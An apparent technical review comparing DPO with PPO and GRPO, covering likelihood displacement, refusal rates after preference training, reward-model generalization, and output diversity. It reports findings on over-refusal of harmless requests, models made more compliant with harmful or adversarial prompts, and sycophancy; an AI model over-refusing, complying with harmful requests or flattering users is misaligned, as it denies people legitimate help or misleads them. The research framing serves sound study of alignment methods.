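DPO sometimes lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to responses with the same meaning, such as another spelling of "yes". They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to responses much worse than the chosen one.

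A model with one adjustable number shows how this can happen. Suppose it can answer "Yes", "No" or "Never", and training can only make it more or less affirmative. On that scale "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The only preference pair marks "No" as better than "Never". "No" is the more affirmative of the two, so DPO makes the model more affirmative. Each step multiplies an answer's probability by $e$ to the power of its position, then rescales the three to add up to one:

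| | Yes | No | Never | DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0.69 |
| After one step | 29% | 68% | 3% | 0.64 |
| After two steps | 76% | 24% | under 1% | 0.60 |

The loss falls at every step, while the model goes from usually answering "No" to usually answering "Yes". PPO wouldn't necessarily avoid this, because a reward model that could distinguish answers only by how affirmative they are would also learn from the pair to score "Yes" highest.

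The same effect appears in real models, which can adjust far more than one number. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely. Their analysis attributes the drop to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The more alike these are, the more probability the chosen response tends to lose. Contradictory data and response length can't be the cause, because the training used one prompt at a time and one-word answers.

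### When refusal training reduces refusals

In the same paper, Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement matters for safety. They took the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which already refused most unsafe requests, and sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt. A judge marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and when both or neither of the responses were refusals, a reward model chose the better one. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

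On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. This happened even though no pair marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal. The responses came from the model being trained, a source that worked well in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Sampling from the starting model evidently doesn't prevent a drop in refusals when the two responses in a pair are nearly alike.

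As a remedy, Razin and colleagues propose removing such pairs. Their measure, the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity), is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w\cdot S_l - S_w\cdot S_w$$

where $S_w$ adds up the internal vectors that the model computes along the chosen response, and $S_l$ does the same for the rejected one. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Computing it takes one forward pass, about a quarter of the operations of a DPO run by the earlier count. Subsets of UltraFeedback with higher scores showed larger drops in the chosen responses' probability. Counting how many characters differ between the two responses predicted nothing useful.

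Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. A team using this filter would therefore have to discard most of its labels.

The experiments used DPO and a few related offline losses, so they don't show how PPO would have performed on the same pairs. PPO would at least have sampled the harmful answers as they became more common, and its reward model would have been trained on some pairs in which such answers were rejected.

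Refusal training can also fail when the two responses are easy to tell apart. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three DPO attempts that didn't stop the model from complying with harmful requests. One of them used such a pair, a good refusal and the model's own harmful answer. The report's explanation is that DPO compares the probabilities of two complete texts, while the model's behaviour depends largely on the first word it picks when it writes freely. A better margin during training was therefore a poor guide to whether the model would refuse.

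### Limiting the pull of rejected responses

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, change the loss instead of the data, so that it no longer approaches zero merely because the rejected response's probability does. Their version, BDPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

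At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can't fall below half the reference model's probability. Reducing the rejected response's probability to zero therefore lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.66 at $\beta = 0.1$, and any further reduction must come from making the chosen response more likely. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability as long as every step lowers the loss. In the example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", BDPO's loss would fall to 0.68 after the first step but rise to 0.72 after the second, so training would stop before "Yes" became dominant.

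On IFEval, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 27.2 with BDPO and 25.3 with DPO, and a 7-billion-parameter one scored 74.3 and 72.7. Each score comes from a single training run tested on 541 prompts and has a standard error of almost 2 points, so these gains could be due to chance. The other test was school maths, where the smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.0%. Neither test measured refusals, so it is unknown whether BDPO would have preserved the refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

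Cho and colleagues also criticize adding an SFT term. At common settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1), that term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, so training becomes mostly imitation. That may be acceptable when the chosen responses are good refusals, but less so when they are only the better of two mediocre answers.

### Unfamiliar prompts and reworded answers

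Rafailov and colleagues left open how the methods handle unfamiliar inputs. Later researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of how well each method ranks responses it hasn't seen. DPO ranks them using the policy's implicit reward, and RLHF uses an explicit reward model.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO's implicit ones on the same preference pairs, using three models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On other datasets, the explicit reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, and DPO's implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

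A gap of that size can affect the finished model. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that started with a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. The win rate rose to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the new responses, and to 11.1% when DPO's implicit reward labelled them. Making iterative DPO cheaper by omitting the separate reward model may therefore lose most of the benefit.

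The disadvantage depends on what is unfamiliar. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
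| | the same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | maths in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did badly when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. It did better than the explicit reward when a model trained on chat had to rank maths and code. On held-out chat pairs, it scored more than 10 points below the explicit reward, whereas Lin and colleagues had found no gap. They used different models and chose the settings for each method with a search, which may explain some of the difference.

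Razin and colleagues base their explanation on how each reward is computed. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the particular words in a response, so training it to favor one phrasing can lower the reward for another phrasing with the same meaning. In a small test with handwritten responses expressing agreement or disagreement, both rewards ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time.

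They also tested the idea that the implicit reward is worse because a policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, although it couldn't produce any valid routes. This suggests that the gap in ranking accuracy needs another explanation. It doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, who used the difference between checking and writing to explain why DPO's policies are worse.

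Ranking is also only indirect evidence of how a policy answers, as Tang and colleagues' experiments showed. A direct test would give unfamiliar or reworded prompts to DPO and PPO policies trained on the same pairs and score the answers.

### Refusals after DPO and after online training

DPO can work well for safety when the preference pairs are suitable. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a Hausa model that refused 40.5% of harmless requests after SFT. Adding DPO cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test. In *Safety in Batches?* (2026), which studies prompts that combine several questions, DPO reduced the success rate of harmful requests to zero, even for kinds of harm that the training data didn't cover. Over-refusal remains a problem on harder sets of harmless requests, where *CompassDPO* (2026) reports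 high rates for every alignment method it tested. Its own method refused more harmless requests than ordinary DPO did.

Online training has a weakness of its own here, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that are all safe or all unsafe. If a model gives a safe response with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

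If the model responds safely with probability $p$, a group of eight responses has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe ones at $p = 0.5$, but only an 8% chance at $p = 0.01$. The model therefore learns least from the prompts where it most needs to improve. DPO avoids this problem if the refusals come from another source, because the pair contains a safe response even when the model never produces one.

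Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found that about half the groups in such training could be entirely unsafe. They also argue that a common addition to GRPO, a bonus for varied output, can then make things worse by spreading probability over more kinds of unsafe response. Their method, Beacon, has the model imitate a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt and treats harmless prompts separately. The table gives harmful responses on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, and refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, both in per cent:

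| Model | Harmful: before | GRPO | Beacon | Over-refusal: before | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.0 | 34.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.4 | 30.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 53.2 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 49.7 | 12.4 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

GRPO helped a little on the two Qwen models. It helped a lot on the last model, but that model then refused a quarter of harmless requests. The main results show that online training alone doesn't guarantee safety. They don't include DPO, so they don't show whether it is safer than GRPO.

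*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO. Both methods started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B already fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and both used the same 1,600 harmful prompts. For DPO, the chosen response came from Meta's safety-trained Llama and the rejected one from the compliant model. For GRPO, a language model graded each response against up to 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

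| | Harmful requests that succeeded | Adversarial prompts that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 100 updates | 34.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| DPO, 800 updates | 18.4% | 43.0% | 6.5% |
| GRPO with questions, 100 updates | 18.7% | 51.8% | 0.7% |

After 100 updates, GRPO did better than DPO on plain harmful requests, adversarial prompts and harmless requests. With eight times as many updates, DPO caught up on plain harmful requests and did better on adversarial prompts overall, though on one of the seven adversarial sets it failed 80% of the time and GRPO 53%. GRPO still did better on harmless requests. The gap between GRPO and the longer DPO run was only about 12 refusals in 200 prompts, but it was statistically significant in the paper's test.

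The DPO and GRPO runs used the same starting model and prompts but different feedback. The GRPO model also had an extra round of SFT on 500 examples to teach it to draft, criticise and revise its answers. The safety tests counted only the revision, though the drafts could still be harmful. Matching the number of updates also favours GRPO, because by the paper's formula each GRPO update takes 13,360 calls to the grading model, or about 1.3 million over the run. Even the longer DPO run needs nothing comparable. On a fixed compute budget, DPO would probably look better on everything except false refusals.

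Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF experiment, in which PPO clearly outperformed DPO, used the same preference data for both methods, so it remains better evidence on this question than either of these newer studies. But it dates from 2024 and used a model that is now outdated.

### Truthfulness and sycophancy

DPO, the cheaper method, scored higher than PPO on truthfulness in the 2024 comparisons by Ivison and colleagues and by Nvidia. But a score on TruthfulQA, the test Nvidia used, is weak evidence of whether a model invents details in a long answer.

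Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The refusal tests by Dineen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues don't measure it, and it can raise a model's chat score. If raters preferred answers that agreed with them, both DPO and PPO would train the model to agree more. PPO could increase this tendency more than DPO, because it can find flattering answers that no preference pair contains, and its reward model may score them highly. A simple way to compare the methods would be to ask each model the same questions with and without a mistaken opinion from the user, and count how often the opinion changes a correct answer.

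### Diversity of output

Both DPO and RLHF should make a model's answers more alike, because the optimum they share strongly favours responses with even slightly higher rewards.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, with the pre-trained model's diversity as 100%:

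| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed far more diversity from the Instruct model than from the Think model, which had already lost most of its diversity during SFT. Because the stages run in sequence and use different data, the table doesn't show whether DPO narrows a model more than reinforcement learning would from the same starting point. RL-Zero's high figure is also partly due to how little the training changed the model on some tasks. In creative writing, it kept almost all its diversity, but its stories beat the pre-trained model's only about half the time. The fully trained Think and Instruct models won over 97% of those comparisons but lost 63% of their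 diversity. The win rate doesn't measure that loss because it compares single answers.

Online training can also make a model's outputs less diverse. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own correct answers. GRPO lowered all three measures of diversity in every seed, while rejection sampling raised them. GRPO's correct solutions to school maths problems were about 15% less varied in wording, though that figure comes from only two seeds. The chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts was too similar to tell the methods apart.

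Some loss of variety is desirable, because wrong answers differ from each other more than correct ones do. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on instruction following but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. A comparison of DPO with an online method should therefore measure variety among good answers. Otherwise, the method that makes more mistakes may appear more diverse.
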